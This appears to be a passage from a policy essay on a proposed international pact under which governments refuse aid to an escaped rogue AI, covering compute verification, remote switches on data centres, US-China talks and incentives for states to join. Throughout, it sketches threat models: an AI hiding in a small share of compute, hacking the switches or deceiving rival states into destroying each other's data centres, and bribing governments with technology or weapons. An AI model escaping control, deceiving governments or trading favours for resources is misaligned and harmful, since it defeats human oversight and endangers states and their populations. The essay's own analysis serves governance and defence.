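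Two parts of Plan A would be useful for a no-aid pact, one of which is its verification. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

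That 99% is reassuring for a deal about AI development, because a secret project with the remaining 1% could not keep up with the open ones. It is less reassuring for a no-aid pact, because a rogue AI might settle for a small part of that 1% while it looked for more.

The other useful part is a way to punish defection without starting a war. Each side would hold switches that could destroy the other's newer data centres, or each would build its new data centres in third countries within the rival's reach. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If a government gave such a data centre to a rogue AI, its rival could destroy the computers without bombing that government's territory. Only data centres built after the deal would have switches, but if the world's compute doubled every year, they would hold half of it after one year and seven eighths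 after three.

The switches would also be an obvious target for a rogue AI. If it could hack them, or convince each side that the other had cheated, it might get the pact's two strongest members to destroy each other's computers.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario assumes America can command industry as China does and China is as open to audits as America is. He thinks better information would leave the problem of commitment "untouched". This is a fair objection to any pact that relies on inspection, because a government can know exactly what a rival is doing and still decide not to act.

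A no-aid pact would require much less than Plan A because neither country would have to slow down, which may matter most to Beijing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. A promise not to help escaped AI would not lock any country into its current place, though it would remove one way of catching up.

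Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further than Salib and argue that mutual restraint in developing advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Such restraint means giving up profits and perhaps military advantages, so if they are right, the case for jointly refusing to help a rogue AI should be stronger still. But as with any assurance problem, each government would also have to believe that the other found the case convincing.

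The actual talks are at an early stage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. The two announcements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the two sides to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the incident channel, but don't mention inspections or penalties.

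On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The American rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two were friendly in public, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

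Chip controls are the best available tool for denying compute to a rogue AI, but the United States already uses them to hold back China. China could reasonably suspect that a pact built on the same controls had the same purpose. The United States would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that hold its companies' most valuable secrets. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which kept the country out of the League in 1919 and 1920.

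Technical experts may be able to do some of the early work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from both the US and China, draw on earlier cooperation in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* to explore what the two countries could verify together. Kokotajlo thinks the better precedent is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact about supplies and plans while the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project. Officials who already spoke every day could respond to an escape much faster than ones who had only signed a treaty. They might also be able to start talking before either government was ready to sign anything.

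### Paying states to join

The treaty proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team would give members access to shared computing clusters for socially useful AI and give poorer countries technical help. The richest members would pay for most of the early monitoring. Similar benefits in a no-aid pact would also make a rogue AI's offers less attractive, since a government has less reason to take a risk for medicines or industrial software that it can already get safely.

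The desperate government in the earlier example accepted an offer worth 80 because its expected gain of 40 exceeded its expected loss of 30. If the pact already supplied technology worth 30 of that 80, the expected gain would fall to 25, and the government would refuse even without a penalty. Members could also threaten to withdraw the technology from a state they caught helping. This threat would add less to the penalty than it seems, because by then the AI might be supplying a substitute.

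Sharing can go wrong if members hand over the equipment itself. Under programmes to spread peaceful nuclear technology, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. For AI, members could keep the chips in their own data centres and give other countries access over the internet. This would create few new places for a rogue AI to hide, but the countries receiving access would know that it could be cut off.

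Rewards may also encourage governments to look unreliable. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two reactors. It received oil, but the reactors were never finished. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. If a no-aid pact paid the most to the states most likely to defect, others might start talking to an AI to improve their terms. A fixed scale based on income would remove this incentive, but it would leave less for the few governments least certain to refuse an AI.

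Some of those governments might want weapons that members would never share, and a rogue AI could offer them without asking what they were for. Access to safe AI could be worth a lot to a country short of doctors and engineers, but a government that feared its neighbour's army would be more interested in weapons. Members would have to offer such a government protection as well as technology, which is a much bigger promise and one that their own voters might not want them to keep.
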